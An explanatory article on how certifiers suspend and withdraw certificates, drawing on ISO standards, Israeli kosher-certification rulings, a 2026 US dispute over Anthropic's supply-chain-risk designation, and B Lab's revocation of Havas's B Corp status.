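# Revoking third-party certification of AI developers

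## What a certificate says and how it can be taken away

In third-party certification, an organisation independent of buyer and seller checks a company or one of its products against written criteria and issues a certificate if the criteria are met. It is common in food, medical devices, building products and information security. Certifiers and lawmakers are now extending it to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

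The organisation that issues a certificate can usually also withdraw it before it expires. If customers, insurers or regulators require the certificate, this gives the issuer power over the company. That power is limited if the issuer may withdraw the certificate only when the company stops meeting the criteria, because it can then enforce the criteria and little else. But if the issuer may withdraw it for any reason, it can demand almost anything the company would rather do than lose the certificate.

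### The parties

Suppose that an association of fire engineers writes a specification for smoke alarms and registers a logo for alarms that meet it. The association is the *scheme owner*, the body that writes the criteria and owns the label. A separate testing firm tests the alarms and issues the certificates, so it is the *certifier* (international standards use the term "certification body"). A national *accreditation body* checks that the testing firm is competent and impartial. The alarm manufacturer is the certified company, or *holder*. A hotel chain that buys only alarms with the logo is a *relying party*, and so is the insurer that charges the hotels less because they use these alarms. Neither the chain nor the insurer has a contract with the certifier or has seen the test results.

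The scheme owner can also be the certifier. If the fire engineers tested the alarms themselves, they would hold both roles and could change the criteria as well as apply them.

In most schemes the holder pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, identifies this as a potential threat to impartiality. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017), a national edition with identical text, lists the parties with an interest in a certificate as the certifier's clients, the clients' customers, governments, non-governmental organisations and the public. Most of the people the system is meant to benefit therefore do not pay for it.

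### What a certificate attests

A product certificate lists the certifier, the holder, the date, the scope (which products, judged against which standard) and any expiry date. These items come from ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) reprints that standard clause by clause.

An audit report is longer and usually private. It sets out the auditors' findings, the evidence for each, any unresolved disagreements, and a disclaimer that the auditors looked only at a sample. In *Processes for granting, refusing, maintaining, renewing, suspending, restoring or withdrawing certification*, the Australian certification arm of the accounting firm PwC says the client may give the certificate to current and potential customers, while the report is for the client's internal use. A company with several minor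 faults can therefore hold the same certificate as a company with none, and a customer cannot tell them apart.

A licence here means permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A company that loses a certificate can normally keep trading. The difference is smaller when a statute or a dominant buyer requires the certificate, because the company then loses its market even though it can still trade legally. A rating, such as a credit rating, places a company on a scale, and the rater can lower it by one notch. A certificate has no such scale, so a certifier that finds a problem has fewer mild responses available.

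What a certificate means also depends on what the certifier examined. A product certificate attests that a product meets a specification. A management-system certificate attests that an organisation has policies, procedures and controls for some purpose, such as quality or information security, that this system conforms to the relevant standard, and that it works well enough to achieve the organisation's own stated objectives. AI companies already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, which is a management-system standard. Such a certificate does not guarantee that any particular product is safe. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, it does not fully guarantee conformity with the standard either, because auditors check only a sample.

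### From application to renewal

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company applying for certification must describe its sites, operations, legal obligations and outsourced processes, and name the standard it wants to meet. It must also disclose any consultancy it has received on its management system, because a certifier that helped build the system would be auditing its own work.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documentation and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they visit, interview staff, watch operations and examine records to find out whether the company does what its documents describe. They record each *nonconformity* (a failure to meet a requirement) and the evidence for it. A nonconformity is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and several minor ones on the same point can amount to a major one. The company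 must correct major nonconformities before it can get a certificate. If the certifier cannot verify the corrections within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat that stage.

The auditors recommend whether to grant a certificate, and someone who took no part in the audit decides. The same separation applies to later decisions to suspend or withdraw it.

The certificate then normally runs for three years. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary by an American accreditation body, the certifier carries out a first *surveillance audit* within 12 months of the decision, at least one in each calendar year after that, and a full recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. A surveillance audit need not cover the whole system, but it must cover complaints, changes in the company, earlier nonconformities and the company's use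 of the certification mark. The certifier may also visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint. If the company has not finished recertification by the expiry date, the certificate lapses, but the certifier can restore it within six months once the outstanding work is complete.

Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 follows the same order (application, evaluation, review, decision) with a less fixed timetable. Evaluation may mean laboratory tests, inspection or an audit. The scheme owner decides how often surveillance happens and whether certificates expire. Periodic surveillance is compulsory only where the scheme requires it or where the holder may keep putting a certification mark on its products. Otherwise, a product certificate can stay in force for years without anyone checking the product again, and its withdrawal depends on a complaint, an accident or a regulator's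 finding. The current edition is ISO (2012). DIN (2026), the German standards institute, released the final draft of a successor for comment on 28 August 2026, so some of these details may change.

### Reduction, suspension, withdrawal and appeal

When a certifier establishes that a certified product no longer meets the requirements, ISO/IEC 17065 lets it choose among several options. It can continue the certificate on conditions, such as more frequent surveillance. It can reduce the scope, for example so that the certificate still covers the manufacturer's mains-powered alarms but no longer its battery models. It can suspend the certificate until the holder fixes the problem, in which case it must tell the holder what would end the suspension. Or it can withdraw the certificate. The standard sets no fixed number of days for any of these steps.

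ISO/IEC 17021-1 is more prescriptive. The certifier must suspend a certificate if, for example, the management system has "persistently or seriously failed" to meet requirements, the holder does not allow audits at the required frequency, or the holder asks for a suspension. The certificate is invalid during the suspension. The certifier must restore it if the holder resolves the problem, and must withdraw it or reduce its scope if the holder misses the certifier's deadline. According to a note in the standard, a suspension would in most cases last no more than six months. Notes in ISO standards are non-binding guidance, but several certifiers have made six months a firm limit in their own terms, including the Norwegian company DNV (*Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*) and the testing group ALS (*Suspension or Withdrawal or Scope Reduction*). For product certificates,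 the Swiss testing company SGS bases the length of a suspension on the time needed for corrective action (*Procedure for the Suspension and Withdrawal of Certificate of Conformity*, 2021).

| Certifier | Holder's time to respond | Longest suspension |
|---|---|---|
| DNV | Normally 10 working days | 6 months |
| PwC | 10 working days, with a corrective action plan | 6 months, but withdrawal or reduction if the problem remains after 60 days |
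| SGS | 30 days | No fixed limit |

These response periods come at different stages. A DNV suspension normally starts on the day the holder receives the letter, so the holder argues its case while already suspended. SGS handles suspension in much the same way, but before withdrawing a certificate it tells the holder that it is considering withdrawal, gives its reasons and allows 30 days for objections. If a company's customers check certificates weekly, a hearing after the decision takes effect may come too late to help much.

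A certificate holder appeals to the certifier itself. ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO/IEC 17021-1 both require the certifier to have an appeal process and to assign the decision to people who were not involved in the matter. ISO/IEC 17065 also excludes anyone who worked for the holder or advised it in the previous two years, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits the certifier from discriminating against a holder for appealing. Neither standard sets a deadline for the decision, provides for an outside tribunal, or requires the certificate to stay in force during the appeal.

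People who rely on a certificate need to know when it is suspended or withdrawn, but certifiers differ in what they publish. TÜV NORD Hellas, the Greek arm of a German certifier, publishes lists of the certificates it has withdrawn in *Certificate Revocations*. The British certifier BSI shows only active certificates in its online directory, according to a drafting comment left in the published text of its *Policy certification* (2016). A suspended company therefore disappears from the search results, and a customer who looks it up can't tell it from a company that never applied.

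A certifier can lose its own accreditation. UKAS's *Sanctions* describes how the United Kingdom's accreditation body suspends accreditation, usually for up to three months and exceptionally for up to nine, or withdraws it. Holders can also lose their certificates through no fault of their own. ALS's terms, for example, provide for the withdrawal of certificates if ALS stops certifying.

### Grounds for withdrawal

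Most grounds for withdrawal in certifiers' terms are failures to meet the certification criteria. For example, a smoke alarm may no longer sound at the specified smoke density, or a management system may exist only on paper. Evidence from outside the audit can also count. DNV may act on information from public authorities, for instance about a serious accident, but in its examples the evidence has to show that the management system is ineffective or that the company has broken legal requirements relevant to it.

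Other withdrawals follow a breach of the certification agreement, the contract between certifier and holder. Typical breaches are unpaid fees, refused access and misuse of the mark, such as printing the logo on an untested model. A certifier that is refused entry to the factory no longer knows whether the certificate is true, and has good reason to stop vouching for it. Unpaid fees are no evidence that the alarms are faulty, but no certifier can go on auditing for free. TÜV NORD Hellas also lists bankruptcy, which need not involve a failed requirement or misconduct. The holder could read all of these grounds in the contract before signing.

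An *unrelated ground* is a reason that has no bearing on what the certificate attests. The testing firm might withdraw the certificate because the manufacturer's chairman gave money to an unpopular political party, or because the manufacturer bought batteries from the firm's competitor. Even though the alarms work and the manufacturer has paid its fees, a hotel that learns of the withdrawal will probably conclude that something is wrong with the alarms.

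ISO/IEC 17065 prohibits this by requiring the certifier to confine its requirements, evaluation, decisions and surveillance to "matters specifically related to the scope of certification". However, a note to the preceding clause lets a certifier decline to maintain a contract for "fundamental or demonstrated reasons", such as illegal activities, repeated non-compliance and "similar client-related issues". The note does not require the illegal activity to concern the product, so a conviction for tax fraud might be enough. ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that certifiers should decide on objective evidence, free from the influence of other interests, but this is one of the standard's principles, which its introduction explains are not auditable requirements. The binding rule is more general and prohibits a certifier from letting commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality.

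### Reputation clauses

Reputation clauses in certifiers' own terms can let them revoke a certificate for reasons unrelated to it. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the agreement to include a narrow reputation clause, which forbids the holder to use its product certification in a way that brings the certifier into disrepute. A manufacturer that advertises its certified alarms as fireproof would break this rule, but that misconduct concerns the certificate.

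BSI's 2016 policy stays fairly close to that model. BSI may refuse an application, or refuse to issue a certificate, if in its "reasonable opinion" the client uses BSI's services in a way that may mislead or bring BSI into disrepute. The clause covers refusal, and it concerns how the client uses BSI's services rather than the client's conduct in general. The policy lists grounds for withdrawal separately. That list does not mention disrepute, but it gives only examples, which include any failure to meet BSI's terms of service.

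SGS's 2021 procedure goes further, providing that SGS "shall withdraw" a product certificate "when such action is necessary to protect the reputation of SGS". The holder need not have misused anything. The word "necessary" and the 30-day notice limit this somewhat, but a newspaper campaign over a holder's labour relations could satisfy the clause even if the holder's products passed every test.

PwC need not maintain a certificate for an entity whose activities conflict with PwC's obligations as a certifier, where "in the sole opinion of PwC" the relationship would reflect badly on its good name. The reference to PwC's obligations narrows the clause somewhat. In another respect, PwC's terms are the widest of the three, because PwC is the only judge and the clause applies "notwithstanding the requirements of ISO/IEC 17021 and ISO/IEC17065", the standards that would otherwise restrict it.

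Such clauses can reasonably be defended because a certificate's value depends on the certifier's reputation. A holder that bribes inspectors in another country can damage every other company that uses the same logo, and no drafter can list all such conduct in advance. But the test is harm to the certifier, and association with a holder can harm the certifier even when the holder's certificate is entirely accurate. The three documents show what these certifiers have reserved the right to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they have done, and courts may read the discretion more narrowly than the words suggest.

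### Leverage and inaction

Broad grounds for withdrawing a certificate encourage a certifier to use withdrawal as leverage. The testing firm could threaten to withdraw the logo unless the manufacturer drops a supplier or a sponsorship, even though both are lawful. If most of the manufacturer's sales are to hotels that insist on the logo, it will probably give in, and the firm may never have to carry out the threat.

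The opposite danger is that a certifier never withdraws a certificate. A certifier that does so loses a paying client, may be sued, and sometimes reveals that it should not have issued the certificate. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists a certifier's fear of being replaced by the client among the threats to impartiality. Both the certifier and the holder therefore have reasons to keep the certificate in place, while the hotel guests, who bear the risk, are party to neither contract.

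Protecting against one of these dangers can make the other worse. Thirty days' notice protects a manufacturer from arbitrary decisions by the certifier, but during that time hotels keep installing alarms that may not work, unless the certifier suspends the certificate first.

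## Kosher certificates in Israel: a public certifier held to its purpose

The Supreme Court of Israel has ruled several times on certifiers who use a certificate to control conduct that the certificate does not cover. The certificates concern whether food is kosher, meaning that it complies with *kashrut*, Jewish dietary law. A diner cannot tell by looking at a meal whether the kitchen followed the rules, and a laboratory usually can't either, so observant customers rely on a rabbi who has supervised the kitchen.

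Under the Kashrut (Prohibition of Deceit) Law of 1983, a hotel, hall or restaurant may advertise itself as kosher only if it holds a certificate from the Chief Rabbinate, a state religious authority, or from a rabbi whom the Law authorises, such as the local city rabbi. The rabbi is the certifier, the hall is the holder and its diners are relying parties. A food business may trade without a certificate, but losing one can drive away observant customers and eventually destroy the business, according to The Christian Post's *Messianic Jew Wins Supreme Court Battle in Israel*.

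### The dancer and the banquet halls

Ilana Raskin earned her living as a belly dancer at weddings and other parties in Jerusalem. In late 1988 her bookings fell. Hotel and hall owners told her they feared losing their kosher certificates if they let her perform, and showed her a letter from April 1987. Rabbi Binyamin Adler had written it for the city's rabbinate and religious council, prohibiting "immodest performances" in the halls they supervised. Owners also had to write the ban into their contracts with anyone who rented the hall, and a hall that did not comply could lose its certificate. The rabbinate later changed the form but kept the condition. Raskin could now work only in private homes and a few small restaurants.

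Raskin petitioned the Supreme Court of Israel, sitting as the High Court of Justice, which hears claims against public authorities. In *Raskin v. Religious Council of Jerusalem* (1990), all three judges found for her, and the court barred the rabbinate from making certificates conditional on the absence of belly dancing or other "immodest" performances.

The evidence showed that the rabbinate had tried to control many things besides dancing in this way. In 1989 its officials warned one hotel about hosting a missionary event and another about a women's ceremony to mark the completion of a Torah scroll. They also objected to New Year's parties, Christmas celebrations and Christmas trees. The head of the Jerusalem Hotels Association swore that hotels risked their certificates if they played music on the Sabbath or had a Jewish employee at the main concierge desk that day. Rabbi Yitzhak Kolitz,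 one of the city's two chief rabbis, said on the radio that the rabbinate would withhold a certificate from a venue that hosted events of the Conservative movement, a non-Orthodox branch of Judaism.

The rabbinate's lawyer did not defend these other threats. He told the court that no hotel or food business had ever lost its certificate over such an event. Even if he was right, the number of withdrawals is a poor measure of the threats' effect. Raskin lost most of her work because the halls complied to keep their certificates.

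### How the court read section 11

Section 11 of the Act provides that a rabbi deciding whether to grant a certificate "may only take the laws of kashrut into account". Both sides agreed that these are religious laws but disagreed about their scope. Raskin argued that the section covers only the food and how a business prepares and serves it. The rabbis argued that Jewish law also governs the place where people eat and what goes on there, so a hall could fail even if there was nothing wrong with its food. Kolitz added that a rabbi who certified a meal during a forbidden event would himself commit a transgression.

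Justice Theodor Or, who wrote the main opinion, began with the fact that the rabbis issued certificates under a secular statute. This gave them the same status as any other administrative authority. They had to stay within the powers the statute gave them and consider only relevant matters, and a court could annul their decisions if they did not. A religious term in a secular statute takes its meaning from the statute's purpose. Israeli courts had already given the word "Jew" one meaning in immigration law and another in the law on rabbinical courts.

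Or found the purpose of the Act in its title, which refers to the prevention of deceit, and in its definitions. For hotels, the Act covers only the parts where staff prepare or serve food or drink. On the official application form, applicants name the cooks and suppliers and describe how the kitchen cooks the food. The form has no question about what else happens in the hall. Presenting the bill in 1983, the minister responsible told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that it dealt with food, its preparation and kitchens "and nothing else". The chairman of the committee that handled the bill went further, saying that section 11 barred a rabbi from considering the owner's actions and opinions.

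A 1966 bill had contained the same clause. The legal scholar Menachem Elon attributed its failure partly to the Chief Rabbinate's opposition to the clause. From this, Or inferred that the rabbinate itself had understood the clause as a limit on its discretion.

The court concluded that a certificate means the food is kosher "and nothing more". A hall that serves kosher food is entitled to one, whatever else its owner does. Justice Or left the rabbis free to condemn the dancing in their own names, urge hotels to stop it and advise their followers to stay away, but they could not use the certificate to enforce these views. An abstract published with the translation of Raskin, which is not part of the opinion, calls the prohibited use "leverage" for imposing religious rules unrelated to food.

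The judges still had to separate relevant religious rules from irrelevant ones, and rules on the same subject can be either. Justice Gavriel Bach gave the example of the Sabbath in his concurring opinion. The rabbi may refuse a certificate if a kitchen cooks in violation of the Sabbath, because this affects the food, but not if guests drive to the party or a band plays on the Sabbath. The decision depends on how the violation affects the thing certified, so a list of permitted and prohibited subjects would not be enough.

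### The rabbis' reasons for refusing

By the time of the hearing, the rabbinate's lawyer had conceded that the general laws of modesty were irrelevant to a certificate, and that immodest clothing or mixed dancing would not justify refusing one. He maintained that belly dancing was different, but could not produce a source in Jewish law under which it makes food non-kosher. He offered three arguments that the dancing affected the certificate indirectly.

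One argument was that diners would misunderstand. The Jewish legal principle of *marit ayin* concerns how conduct appears to an onlooker. A diner who saw both the dancer and the certificate might conclude that Jewish law allows the dance, or that a rabbi who approved of such things could not be trusted about food either. The second possibility is close to the harm covered by the reputation clauses of SGS and PwC, since it would damage the certifier's good name without affecting the food. Justice Or replied that the certificate attests only to the food, so it cannot imply approval of the entertainment.

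That settles what the certificate means in law but not what diners think it means, and the court had no survey of them. A certifier worried about misunderstanding can print the certificate's limits on it. Bach quoted a ruling by Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority on Jewish law, on a sports club whose members wanted to eat ice cream after meat. Feinstein allowed supervision because its purpose was to check the food, not to guarantee that the sellers were righteous. The certificate should therefore state only that the food was kosher.

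The rabbinate's argument about supervision was more directly connected with food. It said that Jewish law prohibited the inspector from watching the dance, so he had to leave the hall and could not check what the staff served. Certifiers elsewhere may, for a similar reason, withdraw a certificate when the holder refuses them access. The court accepted that supervision mattered but rejected the claim that the dancing prevented it. A performance lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and the inspector could control what food entered the hall without standing inside it. He already did not watch room service, and no one proposed to withdraw certificates from hotels that served food beside a swimming pool.

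The hotel owners had also offered to serve no food while the inspector was out of the hall, or to hold the performance after the meal. The rabbinate refused, which made the court suspect that supervision was not its only concern. When a certifier rejects a workable remedy for its stated problem, that is some evidence that it has another aim. The evidence is not conclusive, because a remedy may be costly or hard to check, but the rabbinate gave the court little reason to think that these were.

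The last argument was about trust, since no inspector can watch a kitchen at every hour and he has to rely partly on the owner. Rabbi Shalom Mesas, Jerusalem's other chief rabbi, argued that an owner who ignores the laws of modesty may ignore the laws of food too. In reply, Or said that the same reasoning would disqualify anyone who broke any religious law at work. Only fully observant owners could then hold certificates, and section 11 would have no limiting effect.

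Or did not have to decide whether Mesas was right that owners who break one religious rule break others more often. Mesas may have been right, but the court heard no evidence either way. Or objected that the argument has no limit, because a certifier can describe any conduct it dislikes as a sign of bad character. The case would be different if an inspector had caught an owner passing off non-kosher meat, because that dishonesty concerns the food itself. A certifier of AI developers could also make Mesas's argument, by claiming that conduct unrelated to its standards shows a developer can't be trusted.

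### Why the dancer could sue

The rabbinate also argued that Raskin had no right to bring the case because the only remedy was an appeal to the Chief Rabbinate under section 12 of the Act. That appeal is open to someone who has been refused a certificate, but Raskin had never applied for one, and a dancer could not hold one. The court decided that section 12 did not apply to her and that she could petition directly, because the condition had cost her income. She proved the loss with an affidavit and records of cancelled performances.

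The halls could have challenged the condition but had good reason not to. To keep one form of entertainment, a hall that sued would risk the certificate that brought in most of its observant customers, and it could avoid the dispute by booking a different act. Raskin suffered most of the harm from the threat and had no certificate for the rabbis to take away. If only certificate holders could sue, a certifier could enforce an unlawful condition for years by making sure that holders lost less by complying than by suing.

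### A baker and her beliefs

A harder case for the argument about trust arose when the Ashdod rabbinate withdrew the certificate of Pnina Conforti, a baker. Conforti is a Messianic Jew, meaning she believes Jesus was the messiah. According to Glickman, in *Messianic Jew's kashrut certificate revoked*, she had already lost the certificate for her first shop, in Gan Yavne, after residents accused her of missionary work. In 2006 she opened a second bakery, in Ashdod, and obtained a certificate, which the local rabbinate cancelled when it learned of her faith.

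The rabbinate later offered to restore the certificate on conditions that Wagner, reporting for The Jerusalem Post, described as stricter than those for secular Jewish owners. Conforti would have to employ a worker approved by Ashdod's chief rabbi, let the rabbi set that worker's duties and salary, and give a supervisor the keys to the bakery. She would also have to promise not to do missionary work on the premises, a condition that, unlike those about the worker and the keys, had nothing to do with access to the kitchen or with baking.

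In June 2009 the court ruled for Conforti. The justices followed Raskin and held that her beliefs did not make her baked goods non-kosher. The rabbinate therefore had to certify her on the usual requirements and could not demand stricter supervision because of her beliefs.

The rabbinate had a better argument here than in 1990. It maintained that Jewish law makes an apostate's word about kashrut unreliable, so the rule about whom to believe was part of the criteria. The court's president, Dorit Beinisch, rejected this argument when she refused to reopen the case. According to Israel National News, she held that the religious rules on whose word to accept fall outside the "hard core" of kashrut that the state's law covers.

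Aviad Hacohen, an Israeli law dean whom Wagner interviewed, objected to judges deciding which rules are at the core. The objection has some force, because most inspection systems include rules of evidence and an expert certifier may know better than a judge which ones it needs. But if the certifier alone decides what its criteria include, it can escape any limit by adding a rule about the holder's character. The judges avoided ruling on what Jewish law requires and decided only which parts of it the statute made relevant.

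Conforti did not quickly get her certificate back after winning. In December 2009, nearly six months after the judgment, Religion Clause's *Israel's High Court Finds Alternative To Contempt In Kosher Certification Challenge* (2009) reported that Ashdod's chief rabbi had still not complied. Israel's Sephardi chief rabbi, Shlomo Amar, had meanwhile asked the Knesset to remove kashrut from the court's jurisdiction. When Conforti asked the judges to hold the rabbinate in contempt, they told her to apply for a new certificate, according to Izenberg and Wagner's *High Court*. The Jerusalem Post's *'Jews for Jesus baker not kosher'* reported that at a later hearing the judges ordered the rabbinate to prove with documents that it had offered her the same terms as the city's Jewish bakers.

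The delay shows a weakness of this kind of judgment. The court could order the rabbinate to ignore Conforti's religion, but it still relied on the rabbinate to inspect the bakery and issue the certificate. A reluctant certifier can add new requirements, or be slow to check the old ones, while the holder loses customers.

### Describing food without a certificate

A certifier has less power to threaten a business that can reassure its customers some other way. In 2016 the court made this hard for Israeli restaurants. Justice Noam Sohlberg held that a restaurant without the rabbinate's certificate could not present itself as kosher, even if it avoided the word "kosher". The Jerusalem Post reported that he also criticised the rabbinate's system, in which some supervisors visited a restaurant for only a few minutes a week, asked for payment under the table, or would not eat in the places they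 supervised.

An expanded panel reconsidered the question in September 2017, in a case that the Israel Democracy Institute cites as *Gini v. Chief Rabbinate*. By five votes to two, the judges allowed a business to describe truthfully which standards it follows and who supervises them. The business must state clearly that it has no kashrut certificate, and it still may not call itself kosher. Religion Clause's *Israel's High Court Erodes Rabbinate's Monopoly On Kosher Certification* (2017) gives the court's examples: a restaurant may explain that it buys its meat from a certified slaughterhouse, or that it serves only fish with fins and scales.

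The ruling helped Hashgacha Pratit, an independent Orthodox supervision service that had challenged the rabbinate. A restaurant that lost its official certificate could now pay such a service and tell customers about the supervision. This probably weakened the threat of revocation, although a notice that began by saying the restaurant had no certificate was a poor substitute for the word "kosher", which every customer understood. Customers also had to know enough about kashrut to judge the description themselves.

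### Public powers and private rabbis

Section 11 bound the rabbis in *Raskin* because they were exercising a power the state had given them. An earlier case, *Marbek Slaughter House v. Chief Rabbinical Council* (Supreme Court of Israel, 1964), shows why this matters.

The owners of the Marbek slaughterhouse complained that the Chief Rabbinical Council would certify their meat only on conditions that had nothing to do with how they slaughtered the animals. They could sell kosher meat only to butchers who held certificates, and the non-kosher parts only to non-Jewish merchants who gave financial guarantees that none of it would reach Jewish customers. The owners argued that the rabbinate was using the slaughterhouse to force kosher rules on butchers and shoppers who had not chosen them.

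The council did not appear in court. Its secretary sent a letter denying that the judges could interfere in decisions made under religious law. The court treated this as a claim to immunity and rejected it, because the council held public powers and had to answer a complaint that it had exceeded them. On the facts so far, the judges saw no connection between the conditions and whether the meat was kosher. But they decided only that they could hear the case, and expressly took no position on whether the conditions were unlawful.

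President Yitzhak Olshan then imagined a Chief Rabbinate with no official status, existing only through the internal organisation of the religious community. A slaughterhouse might want this body's certificate for its moral and religious influence. He thought the rabbis could then openly require the slaughterhouse to help spread kashrut among all Jews, under the same conditions that Marbek was challenging, and the High Court would have no reason to intervene.

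In *Raskin*, Or made a related point. Before the 1983 Act, a rabbi could grant or refuse a certificate at his discretion without giving reasons, and customers chose food by how much they trusted him. The Act limited who could certify and on what grounds. It also made the rabbinate the sole provider, and Or relied on that monopoly when he held that the rabbis had to arrange adequate supervision even during a performance they disliked.

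Under these cases, therefore, a certifier with public power may use it only for the purpose for which the legislature gave it. A private certifier has no such statute behind it and often has competitors. Part of Or's reasoning would still apply to it as a matter of honesty, since withdrawing a food certificate because of a dancer misleads customers about the food. But the Israeli judgments do not place private certifiers under a legal duty to avoid misleading people in this way.

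### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two American disputes in 2026 tested the same limit on public power exercised against an AI developer. The US Department of War, itself a customer, used statutory powers to exclude a supplier, so neither dispute involved third-party certification.

The supplier was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal court's opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept the department's terms. It refused, and on 3 March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which allowed the department to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's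 products in defence work.

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The statute behind the designation concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a national security system. The judge found that it did not cover Anthropic's conduct and issued a permanent injunction.

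On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority held that this requires no malicious intent. It was enough that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit what the military was able to do with it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge read the statute as requiring malice.

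Both courts asked for what purpose the legislature had granted the power, as the Israeli court did in *Raskin*. They reached different results largely because one statute is broader than the other. A rule that confines officials to a statute's purpose gives a company little protection if the statute describes that purpose broadly.

The courts also disagreed about the motive. The California judge found that the department was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. The appeals court found no causal connection between the designation and Anthropic's speech, and attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On either account, the department had demanded a contract term and excluded Anthropic after the company refused.

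At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could stop buying from the company if it did not trust it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported the government's lawyer's answer that the department had to act quickly and faced a real prospect of "new red lines". The appeals court accepted that no less restrictive measure was available. The Israeli judges had examined the hotels' compromise and found it workable, but the American majority gave the department more latitude because the case concerned national security.

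On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

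## Sustainability labels that judge conduct outside the certified business

No statute like Israel's confines private scheme owners, so they can write criteria that cover conduct far from the labelled product or office. For example, a contract can allow the scheme to end a sawmill's certificate if the sawmill's owners clear a rainforest on another continent, even though this makes the sawmill's timber no worse. Several sustainability schemes have such rules, some much more precise than others.

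### Havas and the Shell account

B Lab, a non-profit, writes the standards for "B Corps" and certifies the companies that meet them. According to its *Agreement for B Corp Certification Terms Summary*, the certificate covers a company's overall social and environmental performance, its transparency and its legal accountability.

Four agencies in the French advertising group Havas were certified B Corps: Havas London, Havas New York, Havas Lemz in Amsterdam and Havas Immerse in Malaysia. In September 2023 it emerged that the oil company Shell had given a large advertising contract to another part of the group, Havas Media, according to Marketing Brew's *Havas loses its B Corp status for work with Shell* (2024). Clean Creatives, which campaigns against advertising for fossil fuel companies, complained to B Lab together with more than 20 certified agencies. These agencies were in the same trade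 as Havas, so they had both a commercial and a principled interest in the outcome.

Mishra's *B Lab initiates formal investigation into Havas' B Corp status* (2024) reported in January that B Lab had opened a formal investigation after an initial review. On 18 July 2024, B Lab announced that the four agencies had lost their certification and that no other Havas company could apply. Clean Creatives' *B Lab Revokes Havas' B Corp Certification Following Backlash to Shell Contract* (2024) reproduces B Lab's explanation, which accepted that the four agencies did no work for Shell but found that Havas had breached the core values in the Declaration of Interdependence, which every B Corp signs. B Lab held the group's conduct against the four agencies because the group used a common brand name.

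Before withdrawing Havas's certification, B Lab had decided to suspend it and require Havas to take remedial action during the suspension. Havas accepted the ruling but declined to take the action. B Lab did not specify what it had asked for, according to DeSmog's *Havas Agencies Lose B Corp Status Over Work For Shell* (2024), so outsiders can't tell whether Havas refused a modest request, such as adopting a policy for screening clients, or a demand to drop Shell.

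### What Havas could have known

The Declaration was a weak basis for withdrawing certification. B Lab's summary of the agreement describes the signature as "a symbol" of commitment to a shared purpose and lists the performance standards separately. The July 2024 explanation does not identify which passage Havas breached.

B Lab had also said publicly that its rules left open which clients B Corps could take. In August 2023, before the news of the Shell contract, a group of certified agencies wrote to B Lab UK to object to a remark in an interview. Their letter, published by The Drum (2023), quotes B Lab UK as saying that it had "not stipulated the exact industries" that B Corps had to avoid. In October, Havas's chief executive, Yannick Bolloré, relied on much the same understanding when he told the trade magazine Campaign that B Corp allowed work with controversial industries "as long as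 we are making things better".

An undated letter to applicants from B Lab's risk committee was more specific. It set limits on serving clients in certain industries, such as 0% for tobacco and 1% for gambling. The limit for fossil fuels was 5%, but the entry named only coal mining and oil sands, not oil and gas in general. The committee also warned that B Lab might ask about a company's client practices if it received material complaints, but did not say which answers B Lab would accept.

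The rule about names was clearer but did not quite settle the case. Under B Lab UK's *Related entities*, an operationally independent subsidiary can certify without its parent. If the two share a name, the parent must announce within three years that it intends to certify and must certify within six, or, if its revenue exceeds $1 billion, join a separate B Lab programme within three. A parent with a different name has no such duty, so Ben & Jerry's could be a B Corp while its parent Unilever was not. B Lab reasoned that because the whole Havas group would eventually have to certify, the group's conduct was already within the investigation's scope, but this is not in the published rule.

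B Lab UK justifies the rule by citing brand confusion, and a client who sees the B Corp logo beside the name Havas may well not know which Havas company earned it. But a shared name has little to do with who was responsible for the Shell contract, which apparently would not have counted against the four agencies if they had traded under other names.

### B Lab's later standards

B Lab said it was writing new standards and would judge complaints about controversial clients case by case until they were ready. Under the new standards, B Lab refuses to certify companies that earn 1% or more of their revenue from fossil fuel production, gambling, pornography, prisons, tobacco or weapons. Marketing, public relations and consulting firms may earn no more than 1% of their revenue from clients in any one of these industries. An earlier draft would have allowed them to earn 5% from fossil fuel clients.

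According to Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*, new applicants must use these standards from 2026. The limit applies to every entity the certificate covers. Services tailored to a client or industry, including advertising and legal work, count toward it.

An agency can check a limit of 1% of revenue against its accounts before it takes on a client, but the amount allowed depends on whether B Lab judges the agency alone or as part of its group. An agency with revenue of £10 million could earn up to £100,000 a year from oil companies if B Lab judged it alone. A group with revenue of £2 billion could earn £20 million. Judging the group as one company can therefore loosen the rule as well as tighten it. B Lab keeps some discretion over this choice. Its *Certifying Companies with Complex Structures* provides that affiliates linked by brand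 or operations "may be required to certify together or congruently".

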